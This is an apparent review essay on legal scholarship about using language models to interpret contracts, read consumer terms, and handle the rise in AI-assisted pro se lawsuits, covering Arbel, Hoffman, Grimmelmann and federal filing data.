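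For the rest of their cases, Arbel and Hoffman mostly gave chatbots the original documents and asked questions. *Ellington v. EMI* shows how they measure ambiguity. Duke Ellington's 1961 contract split foreign royalties equally after middlemen took their fees, and it bound his record company's "other affiliates". Decades later, EMI was using its own affiliates as the middlemen and deducting their fees before splitting the royalties. New York's highest court held that "other affiliates" unambiguously meant affiliates that existed in 1961, so Ellington's grandson lost his claim.

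Arbel and Hoffman had GPT-4 write 20 versions of the question and asked three LLMs each version 10 times. The most common answer was that the phrase included later affiliates, which suggests that the court was too sure of itself. A dissenting judge had also found the contract ambiguous. Using 20 versions is better than asking a single question, but all of them came from one original. That question asked whether later affiliates were "potentially" covered, which is easier to agree with than a claim that they were covered.

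*Haines v. City of New York* concerns a 1924 contract in which the city agreed to build and run a sewage plant for an upstate community to keep the city's drinking water clean. The contract didn't say how long this duty would last or what would happen if the community outgrew the plant. In 1977 the court held that the city had to maintain the plant for as long as it needed the water, but did not have to enlarge it. Neither GPT-4's nor Claude 2's answers supported the city's claim that it could leave at will, so both models broadly matched the court on duration. On enlargement, Claude 2's output was closer to the court's view, while GPT-4's favored an unlimited duty and relied on a section about extensions made necessary by future growth. Arbel and Hoffman say the court neglected this section, but the words they quote concern sewer lines, and the court did discuss the duty to extend the lines.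 The parties disagreed about whether that duty implied a duty to build another plant.

Arbel and Hoffman tested the use of outside evidence on *Stewart v. Newbury*, a 1917 case about a contractor who stopped building a foundry when the owner refused to pay him monthly. Their letters didn't say when payment was due. The contractor claimed that they had agreed by telephone to payment "in the usual manner", and that builders customarily received 85% at the end of each month. Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 how likely it was that the owner had to pay monthly, first from the letters alone, then with the telephone call, then with the custom. The estimates changed at each step. A judge could use this method to decide whether a piece of evidence is worth a hearing. This seems the most practical of their proposals, because the LLM only has to show that the evidence might matter. The judge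 would still have to decide whether the call took place.

### From the law review to the courts

In *Will Artificial Intelligence Make Contract Interpretation Easier?*, Telman described the article's early reviews as glowing and noted that the law professor Jeff Lipshaw had already posted one. Omri Ben-Shahar reviewed it favorably for Jotwell, an online journal in which scholars recommend work they like. He teased his colleagues that they dislike plain meaning because it leaves them little to theorize about.

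Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, cited the article in two opinions in 2024. In *Snell v. United Specialty*, the question was whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" also covered installing a trampoline in the ground. Newsom asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and both answered yes. In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and his sentence depended on whether he had "physically restrained" anyone. Newsom asked three LLMs, 10 times each, for the phrase's ordinary meaning. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required tangible force. This counted against the longer sentence, which the court nevertheless upheld.

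In 2025 Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's highest court used ChatGPT for something other than interpreting words. His colleagues had overturned a woman's conviction for leaving a dog in a hot car, finding too little proof that the dog was likely to suffer. Deahl dissented, partly because ChatGPT had answered unequivocally that such conditions are harmful. He treated this answer as some evidence of common knowledge, but warned that ChatGPT is not a good proxy for it.

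These opinions were concurrences and a dissent, so no LLM decided any of the cases, and only *Snell* involved a contract. Newsom gave the LLMs a short question, where Arbel and Hoffman would have supplied the whole policy, but he followed some of their other advice. They want judges to disclose the model, its version and settings, and every prompt, and ideally to link to a saved copy. They also want judges to try several prompts and more than one model, watch for manipulation, and consider whether the parties gave a word a private meaning. They admit that this takes some expertise and that state trial judges don't normally run code.

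### Do the answers hold up?

Grimmelmann and colleagues put Newsom's two *Snell* questions to GPT-3.5 and got the opposite answer on the trampoline. Chatbots choose words partly at random, and each word affects what follows. If the definition of landscaping happened to list two man-made features, such as fences and paths, the ratio of yes to no answers on the trampoline rose by 40%. Repeating the question, as Newsom later did, shows how large this random variation is, but it doesn't help if the question itself favors one answer.

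The same problem affects *Famiglio v. Famiglio*, one of Arbel and Hoffman's simplest examples. A prenuptial agreement based the wife's payment on how long the couple had been married when "a" divorce petition was filed. She filed after seven years, dropped the case, and filed again after ten. She would receive $2.7 million if the first filing counted and $4.2 million if the second did. A Florida court chose the first. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to OpenAI's davinci-003 and asked which filing counted. For the next word of its answer, the model assigned a probability of 94.72% to "second" and 0.68% to "first".

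When Grimmelmann and colleagues ran the same test on a later OpenAI model, "first" was more than twice as likely as "second". The result also depended on how the answer began. "First" was twice as likely in "the ___ filing", but "second" was five times as likely in "the date of the ___ filing". Arbel and Hoffman had suggested that a multiple-choice question would be cleaner. On that version, GPT-3.5 gave option A about 91% whichever date was listed there, and a Claude 3 model gave it at least 94%. Two models can therefore agree on a date just because it is listed as option A.

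These were old models, and better ones do remove some faults. In the American Arbitration Association's *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, Hoffman similarly places the work for his own article "many generations ago". GPT-4 seemed less sensitive to the order of the options, but when Grimmelmann and colleagues swapped the spouses' names, the chance that GPT-4 Turbo immediately chose the second date rose from about 18% to 49%. This casts some doubt on Arbel and Hoffman's claim that, unlike human judges, models are not prejudiced by individual pieces of evidence.

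False confidence is a related danger. In a burglary insurance case, GPT-4 gave a 90% likelihood that policyholders would expect payment for a proven break-in by an outsider. It had not surveyed any policyholders, and "90%" was the text it predicted would come next. Arbel and Hoffman explain this clearly and cite research showing that LLMs are highly overconfident when they state their own confidence. They advise readers to trust whether a figure rises or falls and to ignore its size. This is sensible for *Stewart*, where the question was whether new evidence made a difference, but it is little help in *Famiglio*, where a court needs to know which reading is more likely.

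### Whose usage, and whose prompts?

LLMs learn mostly from majority usage, so they may misread a contract between people who speak differently. Arbel and Hoffman take this concern seriously but reply that dictionaries have the same fault and that developers could train models on the language of particular communities.

Timing is harder to fix. People probably mentioned levees and floods together more often after Katrina than when the policyholders bought their insurance. A judge can consult an old dictionary, but ordinary LLMs mix texts from every period. Arbel and Hoffman concede that their method is least useful for old contracts, which would include the 1924 agreement in *Haines*. Training data may also contain the court's decision in the case under study. Many of Arbel and Hoffman's examples come from casebooks, so when an LLM's answer matches the court's, it may be repeating what lawyers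 have written about the case.

The parties may also try to manipulate the results. A litigant can word a prompt to get the answer it wants, much as a lawyer asks a witness leading questions. This problem seems manageable, because the other side can run its own prompts and the judge can ask for competing versions. Manipulation by drafters is more serious, because small changes to a contract's wording might alter how an LLM reads it without a human noticing. A company that writes one contract for millions of customers can test many versions before choosing one, which the customers who sign it can't do. Arbel and Hoffman know of no general solution, although courts could at least strip out hidden formatting.

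### Can a prediction justify a judgment?

Even if an LLM's answers were perfectly stable, Grimmelmann and colleagues would object that nobody has shown that those answers measure what a contract means. People accept a judge's decision largely because the opinion sets out the reasoning that led to it, but an LLM can produce a persuasive opinion without having done that reasoning. Catanzaro goes further in *The Dead Law Theory*, arguing that LLMs manipulate symbols without access to their meaning, and that using them to interpret law is therefore a category error that better technology cannot fix.

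Arbel and Hoffman reply that interpretation is already an attempt to predict what the parties would have said, and that the judge would still make the final decision. This answers Catanzaro fairly well. A thermometer doesn't understand heat, but a doctor can rely on it because people have checked it against known temperatures. The reply is a weaker answer to Grimmelmann and colleagues, because courts can be wrong about what the parties meant, so a model's agreement with courts isn't the same kind of check.

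Hoffman, in *Contract MadLibs*, admits that this objection at first stumped him and Arbel. They responded in a 2026 draft, "Generative Gap Filling", which borrows a technique from the training of language models. They took real contracts, including a rapper's touring deal and a bottle maker's supply agreement, and hid one negotiated term in each. Then they described a dispute that the term would have settled and asked readers to pick the original from four options. They could mark the responses right or wrong because the parties had written the answer down.

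About 465 lay readers answered correctly roughly half the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Lawyers mostly did better, and the LLMs were right 88% of the time. The lawyers did worst on the bottle contract, where they scored 37.5% and lay readers scored 61.6%. Many lawyers chose the usual industry arrangement, which these parties had rejected.

The authors also tested whether the LLMs were using the contract or guessing what such contracts usually say. Without the contract, accuracy fell to 68%, which cut the LLMs' lead over chance from 63 percentage points to 43. About two-thirds of that lead therefore came from general knowledge of such deals. When the authors rewrote the contracts to favor the other side, accuracy measured against the original terms fell to 60%, which suggests that the LLMs did respond to the text they were given.

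In a larger test on 119 commercial contracts from recent securities filings, accuracy was 87%. It was at least 95% for standardized loan documents but only 61% for indemnification clauses, which parties negotiate heavily. All six LLMs got the same five contracts wrong, each of which reversed a market norm. That weakens the advice to check one model against another, since the models are most likely to all be wrong when the parties wanted something unusual.

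This is much better evidence than agreement with courts, and it shows that a contract often contains clues to what its missing terms would be. It doesn't show that LLMs can resolve a real gap. Hoffman acknowledges that terms the parties did write may have left traces elsewhere in the document, and that recognizing an answer is easier than drafting one. The experiment is also weak evidence about disputes over the meaning of a word that is in the contract, such as "flood" in the policy.

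Hoffman and Arbel suggest that the parties could supply the missing justification. In a "choice of model clause", they would name the LLM whose reading a court should consider when the contract is silent, as they now choose which state's law applies. Both sides could query the model before signing. If they saw its answer and left the gap because they were content with it, enforcing that answer would respect their agreement. But if one side disliked the answer and kept quiet to save the deal, the court would be imposing a term that side never accepted. Hoffman expects courts to tell these cases apart by examining what each party asked the model and what they raised in negotiations, which is the kind of outside evidence that makes contextualism expensive.

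## What happens to contracts and courts when AI makes legal work cheap?

Lawmakers protect consumers partly because almost nobody reads the fine print, and courts keep up with their work partly because most people with a legal problem never sue. AI makes it easier to read contracts and to sue. Two of Arbel's articles are about what should happen to the rules that depend on both being difficult.

### Contracts that nobody reads

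Under the duty to read, American courts hold people to terms they had a chance to read, whether or not they read them. Ayres and Schwartz, in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, cite a finding that only one or two in a thousand software shoppers opened the license agreement, and that those few didn't keep it open long enough to read much. Many who tried to read one would struggle, because Benoliel and Becher (2019), in *The Duty to Read the Unreadable*, found that popular websites' contracts were about as hard to read as academic articles. This no-reading problem lets companies write one-sided terms without losing customers, and it makes customers' consent hard to take seriously.

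Much of consumer law tries to make up for this. Some rules require companies to display important terms prominently, some ban the worst terms, and others let judges strike terms down. Ayres and Schwartz have proposed requiring sellers to find out what their customers expect. Even a buried term would then be enforceable if it was at least as good as the median customer expected. In 2019 the drafters of a proposed restatement of consumer contract law offered a "grand bargain", as Berman recounts in *A Critique of Consumer Advocacy Against the Restatement*. Courts would stop requiring meaningful consent, and consumers would get stronger remedies afterwards. Consumer advocates objected that the remedies were too weak.

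In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), Arbel and Becher ask whether technology could solve the problem instead. What they call a smart reader is an AI tool that reads a contract on a consumer's behalf. It would simplify the text, adapt it to the person reading, explain terms and rank the contract against others. Their short account in The Regulatory Review, *Contracts and Privacy Policies in the Age of Smart Readers*, gives an example from a tablet's license. A language model reduced most of a dense paragraph to two sentences, which explained that California law applied unless the buyer lived in the UK. The summary left out a United Nations convention on sales, which hardly matters to someone buying a tablet.

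The rankings could help even people who never use the tool. A company that writes one contract for everybody has a reason to improve it if a minority of customers compare terms and leave. But this works only while the company can't tell who is comparing them. Arbel and Becher concede that companies might offer good terms to customers who seem likely to use smart readers and worse terms to everyone else, a danger Stacy-Ann Elvy also raises in a review for Jotwell.

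Arbel and Becher accept that a rule that exists only because nobody reads contracts loses its justification if reading becomes easy, but they think other reasons for protecting consumers survive. For example, someone who understands an arbitration clause still can't avoid it if every bank uses one. They therefore want courts to avoid expanding the duty to read too early on the theory that anyone with a phone could have understood the contract. According to a summary on the website of Arbel (2022), people misled by a smart reader currently have little recourse against its maker or seller, so the law needs rules on liability for errors. It also needs ways to detect companies that manipulate the tools. Regulators could use existing laws on unfair and deceptive practices against companies that discriminate between users and non-users.

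The warning about the duty to read seems right, because ignoring it would leave consumers to suffer from the tools' mistakes as well as the harsh terms. If millions of people rely on one model, a single misreading could mislead them all. Companies could also word contracts to cause such misreadings, as they could with the LLMs that judges use. Even an accurate summary can do harm if it leads a customer to obey a term that no court would enforce.

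### How well do smart readers work?

Arbel and Becher later tested LLMs on real contracts. The abstract of *How Smart are Smart Readers?* reports that the LLMs cut the contracts' length by 66.9%, saved almost 15 minutes of reading and turned college-level text into text a fifth-grader could read, without losing much essential information. Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses* quotes another version of the abstract that gives the cut as 49%, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Arbel acknowledges in a summary of the study that the LLMs sometimes got legal terms wrong. Readability scores mostly measure the length of words and sentences, so they can't show that a consumer understood the contract or chose a better one.

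In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025), Arbel cites another test, in which GPT-4 matched junior lawyers at finding problems in contracts. It cost about 25 cents a task, compared with $74.26 for a lawyer. Like the junior lawyers, it was more likely to miss a problem than to raise a false one. Missing a problem is the worse mistake for a consumer, because the lack of a warning suggests that the contract is fine.

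Those models are now several generations old, and anyone can paste a contract into a better chatbot. But some of the difficulty comes from the contracts themselves. In *TermSight*, a paper on a newer reading tool, Huang, August and Sundaram point out that contracts are hard to simplify because they are ambiguous, legally binding and connected to readers' values. A better model still needs information about which risks a particular customer cares about.

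### Naming, blaming and claiming

"Judicial Economy in the Age of AI" is about what people do once something has gone wrong. Arbel's example is Eloisa Veles, a housekeeper in Queens whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid her $300. A newspaper article used the word "stiffed" for what a lawyer would call a breach of contract.

In 1980 the sociologist William Felstiner and his co-authors described three steps between suffering an injury and filing a lawsuit. Naming means noticing the injury, blaming means holding someone responsible for it, and claiming means demanding a remedy. Sociologists believe that most grievances end at these steps, and that poorer people drop out more often. To show how AI could help, Arbel told ChatGPT that a landlord wanted him to pay for mold in the basement. It answered that this was typically the landlord's responsibility, and suggested reading the lease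 and perhaps consulting a professional. A lawyer would learn nothing from that answer, but it takes a tenant through all three steps. This is only one example, though, and a chatbot could just as easily encourage a tenant who had caused the mold.

The next barrier is cost. Arbel cites estimates that common disputes cost between $2,754 and $6,370. Suppose a tenant has a $3,000 claim with a 60% chance of success. The claim is worth $1,800 on average, so if suing cost $5,000, she would expect to lose $3,200 and would not sue. If AI cut the cost to $200, she would expect to gain $1,600.

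Cheaper legal work also makes weaker claims worth bringing. If a lawsuit costs $5,000, a $3,000 claim isn't worth bringing, however strong it is. If it costs $200, the same claim is worth bringing with anything above a 6.7% chance of success, and most claims near that threshold deserve to fail. Arbel acknowledges that some barriers do good. Companies that buy old debts rarely sue for less than $500 because it doesn't pay, and cheaper lawsuits would lead them to sue over smaller debts.

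Suppose a court can decide 1,000 cases a year and receives that many. If filings rise to 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a year, and after two years a new case has to wait a year. To prevent a backlog, the judges would have to spend a third less time on each case. If longer filings also add 20% more work per case, the court can decide only about 833 a year, and the backlog grows by 667.

### Legal thermostats

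Arbel expects judges and legislatures to respond to a rise in lawsuits by making it harder to sue or to win. He compares legal rules to a thermostat. When too many cases arrive, judges demand more of plaintiffs until the number is manageable again.

His clearest example is the Prison Litigation Reform Act. After lawsuits by prisoners surged in the early 1990s, Congress required prisoners to complete the prison's complaint process before suing. Senator Orrin Hatch said the law would relieve a system overburdened by frivolous suits. In 2013 the Supreme Court made it harder for employees to prove that an employer had retaliated against them, partly for fear that an easier test would encourage frivolous claims. Judges in large toxic-injury cases sometimes issue Lone Pine orders, which require plaintiffs to produce early evidence of injury and its cause or risk dismissal.

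Arbel also points to *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), in which the Supreme Court began to require complaints to state facts that make a claim plausible. The Court was worried mainly about the cost of exchanging evidence before trial, so the cases are less clearly a response to the number of lawsuits. But their effects support Arbel's concern, since research he cites found that the decisions had little impact on filing except among people without lawyers.

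His statistics on job discrimination are less convincing. Employees must complain to a federal agency before suing, and Arbel calculates that only 3.6% of the complaints the agency left unresolved became lawsuits. But his own figures, 17,270 lawsuits and about 349,310 unresolved complaints, give 4.9%, and another study he cites found that 16% of claims reached federal court. Many employees may also have had weak cases that they would have dropped under any procedure.

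AI would weaken some of the tools courts use to limit lawsuits. A strict pleading standard discourages hopeless cases partly because a careful complaint takes effort, and people with hopeless cases are less willing to pay for one. An LLM can write an elaborate complaint for a hopeless case almost for free, and may invent facts that make it look plausible. Judges might then raise the standard again, which would hurt people with good cases and no lawyer. Higher filing fees would still discourage lawsuits, because AI can't help people avoid them, but they keep out poor people whether or not their cases are good.

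### Have filings risen?

Arbel thought that a doubling of litigation was "not implausible". In a footnote, he told readers to consider his central claim disproven if AI had made no meaningful difference to litigation within five to eight years. Federal records already show a large change among pro se litigants, people who sue or defend themselves without a lawyer. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted their civil cases, leaving out prisoners:

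| Fiscal year | Pro se cases | Share of federal civil cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that count also starts in October, it implies roughly 44,000 to 50,000 for the full year, which would be slower growth than in 2025.

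Total civil filings in 2025 were only about 14% above their earlier average. But pro se cases take up a disproportionate amount of judges' time, and each now involves more activity. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, such as motions and orders, in the first 180 days of a case. Pro se cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 had 23.3 entries on average, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Because the number of pro se cases also grew, their total entries per court rose 158%. Cases with lawyers on both sides also became busier, perhaps because lawyers use AI too.

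Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise, because everyone got access at once, leaving no comparison group. But several patterns suggest that it did. Growth was concentrated in cases that depend on telling a clear story, such as civil rights complaints, and was nearly absent from fields such as patents. In all but six states, the 2025 count was higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analyzed about 2.8 million filings and found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by 3 percentage points a year afterwards. The share did not clearly jump at once, as we would expect if people took up the tools gradually.

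Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other causes. Household debt has grown, and in 2025 federal agencies cut back the enforcement work they had done for people who can't afford lawyers. Debt is a poor explanation because people who fall behind on payments usually become defendants, and the number of cases with only a pro se defendant fell while the number with pro se plaintiffs roughly doubled. The enforcement cuts may explain part of the 2025 increase, but they came too late to explain the one in 2024.

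Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints, written by lawyers and pro se plaintiffs, through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that AI detectors are unreliable and that the study supporting this detector did not test it on legal writing. Almost none of the older complaints set off a false alarm, which answers much of that objection. But lawyers' complaints were overrepresented in the sample, and the software might make more mistakes with other people's writing.

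One litigant who speaks English as a second language called AI "a game changer" in Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. But *The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that showed signs of AI drafting, compared with 53.6% of the others, even though the AI-flagged complaints cited more law. The AI-flagged complaints didn't win more often either. People with weaker cases may be more likely to use AI, so these results don't show that it made the complaints worse.

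Arbel expected many of the beneficiaries to be poor, but that looks doubtful so far. The share of pro se plaintiffs with a fee waiver, a rough sign of low income, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Still, the AI-flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who had not appeared in the data before, so a few serial litigants can't account for them.

There is little sign yet that courts have responded to cheaper legal work by making claims harder to pursue. Shah and Levy found that pro se cases took about as long as before, and that judges' dismissals rose only from about 60% to 63% of the cases that ended within 180 days. This is mildly reassuring, but judges may still be giving each filing less attention, which these figures would not show. The figures also cover only federal courts, while state and local courts handle more than 90% of civil litigation, including nearly all $3,000 claims.

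### Restricting AI or giving it to judges

The case for restricting AI-written filings is that they take almost no effort to write, but the judge and the other side have to check them. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that several courts complained that this checking took time away from the cases themselves. One database recorded 52 rulings on improper AI use in February 2026, up from two in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*. These rulings cover only the misuse that judges caught, so they don't show what share of filings contain errors.

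Arbel opposes both banning AI and requiring people to disclose that they used it. He argues that a ban would most hurt people with no other help, and he expects AI to become so common that disclosing it would be like disclosing the use of a search engine. Both points are persuasive, but neither is a reason not to hold people responsible for false citations, whatever tool they used.

Some courts already take this approach. Ropes & Gray describes a case in which the court told a pro se plaintiff that AI could be valuable to people like him but that he had to verify every citation. The court read his complaint generously but dismissed his federal claims. According to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), New York state judges dealt with false material in at least 13 cases over a year. Only six involved pro se litigants, so a ban on AI for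 people without lawyers would not have applied to the other seven.

Arbel would rather give judges AI tools of their own. He thinks waiting would waste the time available for testing them, and he doubts that Congress would pay for enough new judges. Even redirecting all the money spent on civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their $9.4 billion budget by less than 30%.

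When Arbel talks about integrating AI into courts, he mostly means routine work. Software would label and summarize every document, and a judge could ask in plain English whether a brief mentioned a meeting in Switzerland. Judges could also use LLMs to help interpret disputed terms, but they would still make the decisions. Arbel advises them to treat the software as a diligent but middling lawyer and to check any fact that matters. His evidence that judges already use AI is mostly anecdotal. For example, he cites a British appeals judge who called ChatGPT "jolly useful".

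Checking an AI summary works better for catching false statements than omissions. A judge can look up whether a meeting took place in Zurich, but she won't discover a fact the summary left out unless she reads the whole document, which the summary was meant to save her from doing. Litigants without lawyers are most at risk, because their best point may be buried in a rambling complaint. Arbel also argues that AI, unlike the parties, has no stake in how it summarizes a case. But a party can word a filing to influence the summary, just as a company can word a contract to mislead an AI "smart reader".

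Other objections concern due process and legitimacy. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has examined the idea of a right to a human decision, and experiments suggest that people see human judges as fairer than artificial ones. Arbel replies that keeping a human judge in charge mostly solves this problem. That solution depends on the judge having time to question the software's output, and a surge in cases would leave judges less time to do so.

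Richard Re, another law professor, thinks that if judges let AI draft their opinions, their reasoning would decline and the public would come to see the opinions as boilerplate. Arbel takes this concern seriously when AI drafts whole opinions, but not when it fixes typos or suggests examples. Shah and Levy read current federal guidance as forbidding judges to draft opinions with AI, and they suggest relaxing it. They also raise the possibility of a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

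Arbel's best argument for integration is a comparison with the thermostats, such as higher filing fees. He calls a higher fee a blind algorithm because it turns people away without anyone looking at their cases. An imperfect AI summary at least gives the judge something about the case to question. This is a good reason to use AI to sort and summarize documents, but a weaker reason to let it decide which cases a judge never sees.
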